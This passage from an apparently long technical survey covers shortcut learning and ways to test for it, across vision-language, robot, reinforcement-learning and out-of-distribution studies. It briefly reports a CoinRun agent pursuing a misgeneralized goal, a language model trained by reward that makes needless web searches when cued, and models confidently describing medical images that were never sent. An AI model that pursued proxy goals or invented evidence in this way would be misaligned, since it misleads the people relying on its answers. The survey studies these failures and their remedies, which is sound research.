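The pictures matter more. VLMBias gives its seven tasks equal weight, and several require counting many things or spotting small details, such as the pieces on a full chessboard, the 19 lines of a Go board or the badge on a car. CounterCount mostly uses small numbers, but even there, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Alzahrani and colleagues criticise VLMBias for failing to separate reliance on the usual answer from the ordinary difficulty of counting.

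This cannot be the whole explanation, since the animals in VLMBias have only three or five legs, yet they produced one of its lowest scores. CounterCount often makes a bigger change, such as a giraffe with five heads. Some of its subjects also have a less fixed usual count. A cottage with three chimneys is uncommon but possible, and the models were right on 82% of the altered pictures of housing. They were right on 20% of those showing insects, spiders and similar creatures, which is much closer to the VLMBias results. The models tested on CounterCount are also mostly newer, but no study has tested the same models on both benchmarks to measure how much that matters.

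Results also differ between benchmarks on the effect of model size. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, the larger version of each of two open models gave the usual answer more often than the smaller one. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share rose from 52.56% with 7 billion weights to 67.94% with 72 billion. In CounterCount, larger models gave the usual answer less often in every open family except Gemma-3. A tester should not assume that a larger model will do better or worse on this kind of conflict.

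### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent's actions can reveal which goal it is pursuing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied an agent in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward.

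The researchers then moved the coin to other places. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. This showed that the agent could still play, and its destination showed which cue it was following. A fall in reward alone could also have meant that the new levels were too hard. An agent heading for the end may still touch the coin by accident, so the useful measure is how often it reaches the end without the coin. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made this failure less common.

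The test does not fully determine what the agent learned. An agent that learned to run to the right would take the same path in these levels as one that learned to run to the wall at the end. Telling them apart would require another test in which the two rules lead to different paths.

### A web search that the task does not need

An agent can follow a wrong cue and still get the right answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to use two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. Training rewarded only a correct final answer. The data contained 500 factual questions, which call for a search, and 500 maths problems, which call for code. In one training run, every factual question began with an invented source label like one a web index might attach. The label had no effect on whether the question needed a search.

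They then gave the model maths problems with and without the label. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and DeepMath, which contains harder problems.

| Test problems | Searches without label | Searches with label | Change in search rate | Accuracy without label | Accuracy with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | +39.2 points | 84.4% | 83.0% |
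| DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | +19.9 points | 54.0% | 53.4% |

A tester who scored only the answers would have noticed almost nothing. A model trained on the same questions without labels increased its searches by only 1.4 points on GSM8K when the label appeared, so the label alone does not prompt the searches.

Not every label had this effect. Yang and colleagues also added labels suggesting computer code to the maths problems during training, then tested whether those labels led to needless Python calls on factual questions. Any increases were small, and models that had never trained with the labels showed similar ones. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned to answer factual questions by searching but having made little progress on the maths, so it had no reliable habit of using Python that the label could trigger. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions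 rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between about 45% and 50%.

The kind of label could also explain the difference, so the researchers swapped the labels. Code-like labels on the factual questions raised the rate of needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search, and search-like labels on the maths problems produced no meaningful rise in Python calls. The large effects therefore appeared only when the model had learned to use a tool and the label suggested that same tool.

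Another experiment varied how consistently a cue, an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, accompanied factual questions in training. On DeepMath, the cue raised the search rate by 21.7 points when the match in training was perfect, by 11.7 points when it was 80%, and not at all when it was 70%. Each condition had only one training run of 30 steps, on one model with 7 billion weights, so repeated runs might show a gradual change rather than a sharp threshold.

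As a remedy, the researchers also had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. With this penalty, the source label no longer increased searches on either set of maths problems, and accuracy did not fall. The penalty acts on the decision to search, which a reward for the final answer does not supervise.

### Crossing the instruction and the camera view

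In the robot study described earlier, Gerigk and colleagues paired each of two tasks with its own viewpoint in training, then tested all four combinations of instruction and viewpoint:

| | Viewpoint from task A | Viewpoint from task B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction for task A | Matched, as in training | Crossed |
| Instruction for task B | Crossed | Matched, as in training |

In the crossed trials, a robot that follows the instruction and one that follows the viewpoint try to pick up a bowl from different places. The researchers counted a trial as following the viewpoint if the gripper was nearer to the wrong place when it first closed. Their shortcut rate is the wrong-cue share, W / N, over all crossed trials. This table shows the results for the largest difference in viewpoint, averaged over three training runs.

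| Robot model | Success, matched | Success, crossed | Follows the viewpoint, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older image-and-language component | 37% | 4% | 45% |

In the crossed trials, π0 almost always attempted the task that matched the viewpoint, while SmolVLA never did. SmolVLA failed 90% of these trials for some other reason, perhaps because it could not carry out the movement from an unfamiliar angle. The two models need different fixes, but their success rates alone make both look as if they have learned the wrong cue. A developer can tell the two problems apart only from the record of what each robot attempted.

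The 45% for the last model is an average over three training runs that differed widely, with a standard deviation of 26 points. A single run could have made the model look either fairly safe or very unreliable.

The researchers repeated the test on a real robot that places a cup on the left or the right. In training, a purple cup always went left and a green cup right. When the cup's colour conflicted with the instruction, the SmolVLA variant followed the colour in 17.5% of trials. They then trained it on demonstrations in which a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. When both cues conflicted with the instruction, the variant followed the cues in every trial. Passing a test with one weak cue is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass with a stronger cue, or with several that agree. Each condition used one trained model and 40 conflict trials.

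Running a robot hundreds of times is slow, so Gerigk and colleagues also looked for a sign of the shortcut inside the network. They recorded the numbers from which the model computes its movements and averaged them for each matched combination. For a crossed case with internal numbers h, they computed

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Here c_task is the average for the matched case with the same instruction, c_cue is the average for the matched case with the same viewpoint, and ‖·‖ is the distance between two lists of numbers. If m is positive, the crossed case is closer to the matched case that shares its viewpoint. Ranking 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference by m gave nearly the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate (rank correlation 0.83). Computing m requires only the first camera image of each trial, but the tester must already know which cue to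 cross.

Their remedy adds a small classifier trained to identify the task from the image features, and trains those features to make the classifier fail. For π0, this reduced the shortcut rate from 99% to zero and raised success on crossed trials from 0% to 48%. The researchers chose the remedy's strength partly by its success on crossed trials, so the gain may be smaller for an untested cue. The remedy also did not erase the cue, since a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features, even though the robot no longer acted on the viewpoint.

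## Removing the evidence and sending nonsense inputs

Removing the evidence needed for a correct answer is often easier than building inputs that set two cues in conflict. For example, a tester can ask about an X-ray without supplying it. The model should then decline to answer or report low confidence. If it has to choose an answer, its accuracy should be no better than guessing.

Accuracy above that level shows that the rest of the input contains a usable cue, but not that the model uses this cue when the evidence is present. Suppose two models each answer 40% of a set of five-option questions correctly without the pictures and 70% with them. One might examine every picture and use the wording alone only when there is no picture, while the other might answer from the wording whenever it can and examine the picture only when it can't. Both would have the same scores, even though only the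 second relies on the wording alone when a picture is present.

To distinguish a model that uses the picture from one that relies on a cue in the wording, the tester has to restore the picture and then change either the picture or the wording. If a new picture supports a different option, the model that uses the picture will change its answer, while the other will often repeat its old one. The tester can also keep the picture and weaken the cue, which should lower the accuracy of only the model that relies on the cue.

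The score should also allow for guessing. If a₀ is the accuracy without the evidence, a₁ the accuracy with it and c the accuracy of guessing, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives is

(a₀ − c) / (a₁ − c)

For the two models above, this is (40 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 40%. The simple ratio 40/70 would give 57%.

### Half a sentence pair, hidden lungs and 5% of the pixels

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the second sentence of each pair in a widely used data set. The classifier was right about two thirds of the time, compared with about one third for guessing. The people who wrote those sentences had left traces of the label in their wording, such as "nobody" in many contradictions.

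X-ray classifiers had a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many groups combined images from several archives, with all the COVID-19 cases coming from one of them, so a network could make the diagnosis by recognising the archive. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify the archive. They measured its success on each pair of archives by AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random image from one archive above a random image from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.999 for every pair.

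They then trained networks to separate the COVID-19 images from two of the other three archives and tested them against the one left out, again with the lungs hidden. The AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.68 for two of the left-out archives, so most of the cue had gone. For the other, which contains children's X-rays, it was 0.42 or lower. The children's images probably looked even less like the adult "no COVID-19" images than the real COVID-19 cases did.

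These experiments show that the edges of the images were enough to identify the archive. They don't show that any published classifier used the edges, but they made the high published accuracies hard to interpret, because nobody could say how much of the accuracy came from the lungs. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020) reviewed 61 studies and found that none had produced a model of potential clinical use.

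In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked pixels in images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Their program masked one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced the network's confidence least. One network correctly classified 95.2% of the full photographs and 94.8% of those with only 5% of their pixels left, about 51 pixels each. People recognised only 19% of such pictures. When the program kept a random 5% instead, the network's accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing.

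New networks trained only on the surviving pixels classified about 95% of similarly masked test pictures correctly. Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels carry real statistical patterns in the data. However, the arrangement of the pixels may itself reveal the label, because the program chose pixels that preserved the first network's prediction, which was usually right. Random subsets do not control for this. A second network of the same design, trained on full photographs, correctly classified only 25.8% of the pictures masked for the first. The pixels are therefore sufficient for one network, but they may not be what it uses on a full photograph.

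### Medical questions without the picture

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft ran several such tests on vision-language models in *The Illusion of Readiness* (September 2025). They used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question had a short case description and one or more images. Clinicians also selected 175 NEJM questions that require the image, whose text may be only "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing would score 20% on these.

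| Model | NEJM, with / without image | JAMA, with / without image | Image-dependent questions, with / without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

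The JAMA scores are weak evidence of a shortcut. Clinicians judged that most JAMA questions can be answered from the case description, so removing the image left much of the legitimate evidence in place. The 175 selected questions make a better test. GPT-5 kept 38% of its above-chance accuracy on them, which is too much to be luck. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but ranking the models by accuracy alone would put GPT-4o last.

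Gu and colleagues then looked for the cue in the answer options. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more of the wrong options with options from other questions, reaching 20.0% when they had replaced all four. The original set of options must have helped. The wrong options may resemble the right one in a way that reveals it, or the model may have memorized the options from a published copy of the question. In another variant, they replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, about the gain expected from simply ruling out "Unknown".

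Two of their tests bear on whether the models use such cues when the image is present. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points without the image but not with it, so the order of the options probably matters little on ordinary questions. However, the 5.7-point drop amounts to only ten questions.

In the other test, the image swap, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a previously wrong option. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret this as reliance on learned associations between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would repeat its old answers and score near zero, so GPT-5 evidently used the new image about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret. They report only accuracy, not how often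 the models repeated the original diagnosis, which would be a better measure of the shortcut.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Models often go further than guessing and describe the missing image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro often named urgent conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack.

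On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This ratio (a₀/a₁) overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. One benchmark consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images could keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's wording contains clues to the answers. It is much weaker evidence about how the multimodal models reached their answers, because the text-only model had trained on over half a million of the benchmark's questions.

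Benchmark designers often screen for questions that models can answer without looking at the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under this instruction than when it received the same questions with no mention of the missing image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two different modes, although they infer this only from its answers. Whether or not they are right, a screen that asks models to guess will miss some of these questions.

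They propose a stricter filter, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions were left in each of three benchmarks. The filter also tests whether the models use the images, because a model that ignored them would repeat its wrong answers and score close to zero. On the remaining questions in MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with the images, so it clearly uses them there. On those in MicroVQA, which covers microscopy, it scored 15.4%, no better than guessing among five options. The microscope images may be too hard for it, or it may still be answering from the text. Comparing its individual answers with and without each image would help distinguish these explanations.

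### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the training loss. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model overall by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, so the difference is the information the image adds once the question is known. If half the answers to a yes/no question are "no", the image can add up to 1 bit. If 95% are "no", it can add at most 0.29 bits, and training does little to make the model use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises an invented description.

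To supply those examples, they trained models on each question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same general kind, and a wrong image of another kind. The target response for the last three was to decline to answer. They applied this training to ten models, some of them several times, and tested them on 1,000 held-out questions. With a blank or wrong image, the models answered as if the evidence were there in 45% to 88% of cases before the training and 3% to 18% afterwards.

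Most of the remaining failures, none of which involved blank images, were on wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. These are also the hardest images for people to judge, and two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases. The training also made models reject some valid images. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of the same model, so a developer would need to check it for each run.

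### Confidence in images of nothing

A tester can also replace the evidence with an input that contains no object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary search to find images that raise a network's confidence in a chosen label. Some looked like television static, which the network labelled "lion" with 99.99% confidence.

This is possible because the confidence score compares the labels with each other. It does not measure how closely the image resembles the training data. If f_k(x) is the network's score for label k, its confidence in that label is

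exp(f_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

A pattern can therefore receive nearly full confidence if it suits "lion" slightly and every other label much less.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that one common type of network becomes more confident the farther an input lies from the data. A ReLU network consists of units that output max(0, t), so each unit either passes on a number t or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between these states, the whole network is a linear formula:

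f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k

The switching points divide all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own v_k and a_k. Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that it moves outward along a straight line, or ray. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and enter it again. Since their number is finite, the ray must eventually stay in a single region. From then on, the gap between the leading label k and any other label j is

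f_k(αx) − fⱼ(αx) = α(v_k − vⱼ)·x + (a_k − aⱼ)

The first term grows with α and the second stays fixed. Dividing the top and bottom of the confidence formula by exp(f_k) gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap))

where the sum covers all the other labels. Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the confidence approaches 100%. Suppose there are two labels, the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of α, and the fixed term is zero. The confidence is then 62.2% at scale 1, 92.4% at scale 5 and 99.3% at scale 10, since 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.993. The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels have the same v in the final region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the effect.

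The proof requires inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values have a maximum, so it does not directly explain the evolved images. It applies better to a sensor reading in the wrong unit. But Hein and colleagues found similar behaviour within the permitted range. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the values back into the permitted range, the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images.

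They then trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise, including the nearby noise patterns that produced the most confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, which corresponds to equal probability for each of the ten labels. Its confidence fell from 80.0% to 26.3% on photographs of house numbers, but stayed at 76.4% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of object in the same style. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an output class can stop confidence from growing without limit on inputs far from the training data, but this does not necessarily protect against unfamiliar inputs close to that data.

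### How well detectors recognise unusual inputs

A separate detector might recognise unusual inputs that a classifier cannot. The simplest detector rejects inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence, but it would have accepted many of the disabled binding sites. More complex detectors examine the network's internal values. Researchers test a detector on ordinary images mixed with images from other data sets and usually report AUROC.

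These detectors work much better on images that obviously differ from the training data than on similar ones. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), the ReAct detector reached an AUROC of about 95% on one collection of species photographs but only about 73% on SSB-hard, which was chosen to be close to the training categories. For a CIFAR-100 network, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 80.3% for simple confidence on similar photographs. Several more elaborate methods score within a point of that, and some score far lower. With simple confidence, a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly misclassifies about 55% of the other.

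Higher published figures may reflect a shortcut. Developers often tune a detector on some images from an unusual data set and test it on others from the same set. The detector can then succeed by recognising that data set, much as the X-ray networks recognised an archive. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect by tuning detectors without any images from the test data set. The table shows average AUROC across 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 designs.

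| Detector | ImageNet, same data set in tuning | ImageNet, data set left out | CIFAR-100, same data set in tuning | CIFAR-100, data set left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear rule with 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear rule with all internal features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the most flexible linear rule appeared to be the best of the three, but on an unfamiliar data set it did worse than no tuning.

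A short formula accounts for the loss. Let Δ be the average displacement of an unusual data set from the ordinary images in the network's internal features. A linear rule tuned on that data set points along Δ and separates the two groups by the full length ‖Δ‖. A rule tuned on other data sets points in another direction, at an angle θ, and separates them by only ‖Δ‖cos θ. The difference is

‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ)

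The directions agreed well for measures that don't indicate which category an image resembles (average cosine 0.91) and poorly for features that do (average cosine 0.42). Adjusting a single constant on a designated validation set caused no such loss, so modest tuning appears safe.

### Questions with missing or impossible premises

A written question can also lack the information needed to answer it. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes language puzzles unsolvable by deleting one example from each, so that each can be compared with its solvable original. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a premise or made it vague in 274 mathematical, logical and everyday problems. They score asking for the missing fact highest, then giving a formula with the unknown left in it, then declining to answer, and they score inventing a value lowest.

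Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 22.8 before reinforcement learning. Training that rewarded only correct answers to solvable problems reduced the score to 8.7. The score rose to 51.7 when about 30% of the training problems lacked a premise and the reward followed the same order of preference as the test. Accuracy on school-level maths problems was then 91.5%, compared with 93.9% after the answer-only training.

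The harm from answer-only training depends on the model and the measure. A Llama model's score rose slightly after this training, from 3.3 to 6.2. On another set of unanswerable problems, the training hardly changed Qwen3-8B's result on a simpler measure of whether it declined to answer, but sharply lowered its score on the measure that distinguishes types of response. The new training's advantage may also come partly from using the same categories in its reward as in the test.

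False premises can be harder to detect than missing ones. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) finds that models check a problem when information is missing, but tend to adopt an unsupported value if it lets them complete the solution. They did not adopt equally unsupported statements that didn't help with the solution. A tester who only deletes premises may therefore overestimate how well a model handles false ones.

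Some models can spot a fault and still treat the question as sound, as in Yang and Wang's engineering problems. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern for faulty science questions, which models can often identify when told to check but answer anyway when simply asked. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that models often fail to recognise the fault at all, using 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rest on a false assumption. When asked directly whether the premise was sound, four open models scored only 0.64 to 0.67 at separating the two halves, where 0.5 is chance. A fifth scored 0.43 because it called nearly every question sound. Telling these models to point out false assumptions would help little, since they mostly fail to recognise them.

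Larger commercial models vary widely on BullshitBench, a set of technical-sounding questions that make no sense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted such questions at least half the time until late 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began challenging more than 70% of them. In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* added results for the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly challenged 34 of 100 questions and partly challenged another 39.

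Three language models grade the responses, and Arena reports that they agree about 80% of the time. One is a Claude model, which could favour its own family, though averaging the grades limits its influence. A larger weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, with no valid counterparts like those in Yang and Wang's pairs. Adding valid questions that look equally strange would show whether a model that challenges nonsense can also recognise a valid question.

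## Looking for a wrong cue that nobody has named

A tester has to suspect a cue before removing it or setting it against another. Testers who have no particular cue in mind usually choose a data set for the same task that other people collected from another source. They hope that shortcuts from the training data will stop working there, so the models that rely on shortcuts least should score highest. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using shortcuts that researchers had already identified.

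### Whether other data sets reveal known shortcuts

They studied ten models that answer a question by copying a phrase from an accompanying passage. All ten had learned the task from SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that such models may assume that the answer:

- contains words from the question
- shares rare words with the question
- is close to the question's words in the passage
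- has a particular length
- is the first item of the right type, such as the first person named when the question begins with "Who"

For each shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues divided SQuAD's held-out questions into those it can solve and those it cannot. If a model's accuracy is a₁ on the first group and a₂ on the second, its reliance on the shortcut is

relative drop = (a₁ − a₂) / a₁

A model whose score falls from 90% to 81% has a relative drop of 10%. Some of the drop may reflect ordinary difficulty. For example, answer length produced the largest drops, 10% to 17%, but unusually long answers are also harder to copy out exactly. Comparisons between models are safer than the absolute numbers because all the models faced the same questions.

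The researchers then ranked the models from least to most reliant on shortcuts, and from highest to lowest score on each data set. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give a value of 1, and unrelated rankings give a value of about 0. The last column of the table comes from a further experiment in which one type of model, RoBERTa-Large, was trained on each data set in turn.

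| Data set | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop after training on this data set |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

The paper's own summary table gives slightly higher agreement for TriviaQA (0.87) and AdversarialQA (0.78). NaturalQuestions, with τ at 0.09, orders only about 55% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance, while SQuAD's own held-out questions order about 85% correctly. TriviaQA's lead over SQuAD is much less certain than this gap, since it amounts to two or three of the 45 pairs.

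T5-Large scored highest on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop was 4.65%. The two models that tied for the best ordinary SQuAD score had smaller drops, 3.61% and 4.07%. A developer who relied on either test on unfamiliar data would have chosen a worse model than one who relied on the in-distribution test.

One reason may be that a shortcut learned from one data set can raise the score on another, since the data sets evidently share shortcuts. The last column shows that models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD itself, and even those trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied significantly on some of them. The fivefold difference may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured every drop on SQuAD, which was unfamiliar to the models trained on other data sets.

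Some data sets make better tests than others, and shared shortcuts do not explain why. TriviaQA was the best test but nearly the worst training set. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so scores on them may mostly measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar layout.

### When scores on two data sets rise together

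Image classifiers show a regularity that can make data from another source look more informative than it is. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their in-distribution accuracy with their accuracy on shifted data. The results often fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The constants a and b depend on the pair of data sets. For ImageNet and a newly collected copy of its test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

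There were exceptions. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. The linear trend was also weaker for some artificial changes to the images, such as added noise. On one set of camera-trap photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports downward trends on Camelyon17 and on four of five other data sets. Harmful shortcuts can produce such trends. If backgrounds were swapped between two data sets, the models that relied on them most would do best on one and worst on the other, so the line would slope down. Many researchers had taken the upward lines as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. Teney, Lin and colleagues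 retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks for different lengths of time and plotted each network separately. Among versions of the same network, higher accuracy at familiar hospitals tended to go with lower accuracy at the new one. The trend disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only one training length, which may explain why earlier studies missed it.

An upward line can also hide a downward trend in most of the data. Suppose model A scores 70% on three quarters of the shifted examples and 50% on the rest, while model B scores 68% and 70%. B scores higher overall, 68.5% to 65%, although it scores lower on the larger group.

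In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden trends. For each data set, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then used a program to search for a subset of those examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and confirmed the trend on models the program had not used. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

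| Shifted data | Examples | Largest subset with a downward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments mentioning other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects from another photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
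| Animals at another camera-trap location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

On the X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 over the subset. Random subsets kept the upward trend, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlation.

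However, a consistent difference in labelling might explain part of it. If the new hospital labels some findings differently, the models that best fit the original labels will match its labels least well. The subsets also come without names, so a tester still has to find the cue. The X-ray subset had a higher share of certain conditions of the lung lining, but language models gave unreliable descriptions of what set the other subsets apart.

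### Why a high shifted score does not rule out a shortcut

A model can rely on a shortcut and still be above the line, meaning that it does better on shifted data than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. In the cow and camel example, suppose the background agrees with the label in 95% of the original photographs and 98% of the new ones. A model that uses only the background rises from 95% to 98% accuracy, while one that uses only the animal stays at 95%. If most models use the animal, the model that uses only the background will be above the line.

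Methods that predict a model's accuracy on new data have a related weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current methods fail on data with subgroups in which a misleading attribute is strongly tied to the label, but work much better on subgroups without such a tie.

For models trained on much of the public web, it may be unclear which data are shifted. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that had no special training for these tasks on their subsets, the downward trends disappeared. The correlations were 0.62 or higher, and 0.94 for the X-rays. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. Since the models had no designated training set for the tasks, the "familiar" and "shifted" images may both have been new to them, or both may have been in their training data because many of the collections are public.

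A tester can reduce this uncertainty by collecting new private data or, as in the cyclone experiment, by controlling what the model trains on. The tester can also edit the input. Removing an irrelevant cue should not change the label, whether or not the original example was in the training data, but a model that has memorised the example may still answer correctly for the wrong reason.

### Grouping the errors

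In error slicing, the tester groups test examples by recorded facts, such as the hospital or the patient's age, or has a program cluster them by the model's internal values. The tester then looks for groups with unusually high error rates. The examples in such a group may share a feature that hints at the wrong cue. In the collapsed-lung example, the missed cases might be mostly patients without a chest tube.

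That would be a good lead but not proof, since patients without a tube may also have smaller collapses that are harder to see. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a slice does not show whether its errors come from one wrong cue, several, or a lack of evidence for the right answer. Slicing by recorded facts also misses any cue that nobody recorded.

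A group can also have a high error rate by chance. Among 200 groups with no real difference, a test at the usual 5% level will flag about ten. The tester should therefore look for high-error groups in one half of the data and check them in the other half.

### Comparing where models find their evidence

Another approach uses attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output. Looking through maps one by one helps little if people cannot see the cue. For example, a network can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but doctors generally cannot identify the features it uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that compares maps across a whole data set.

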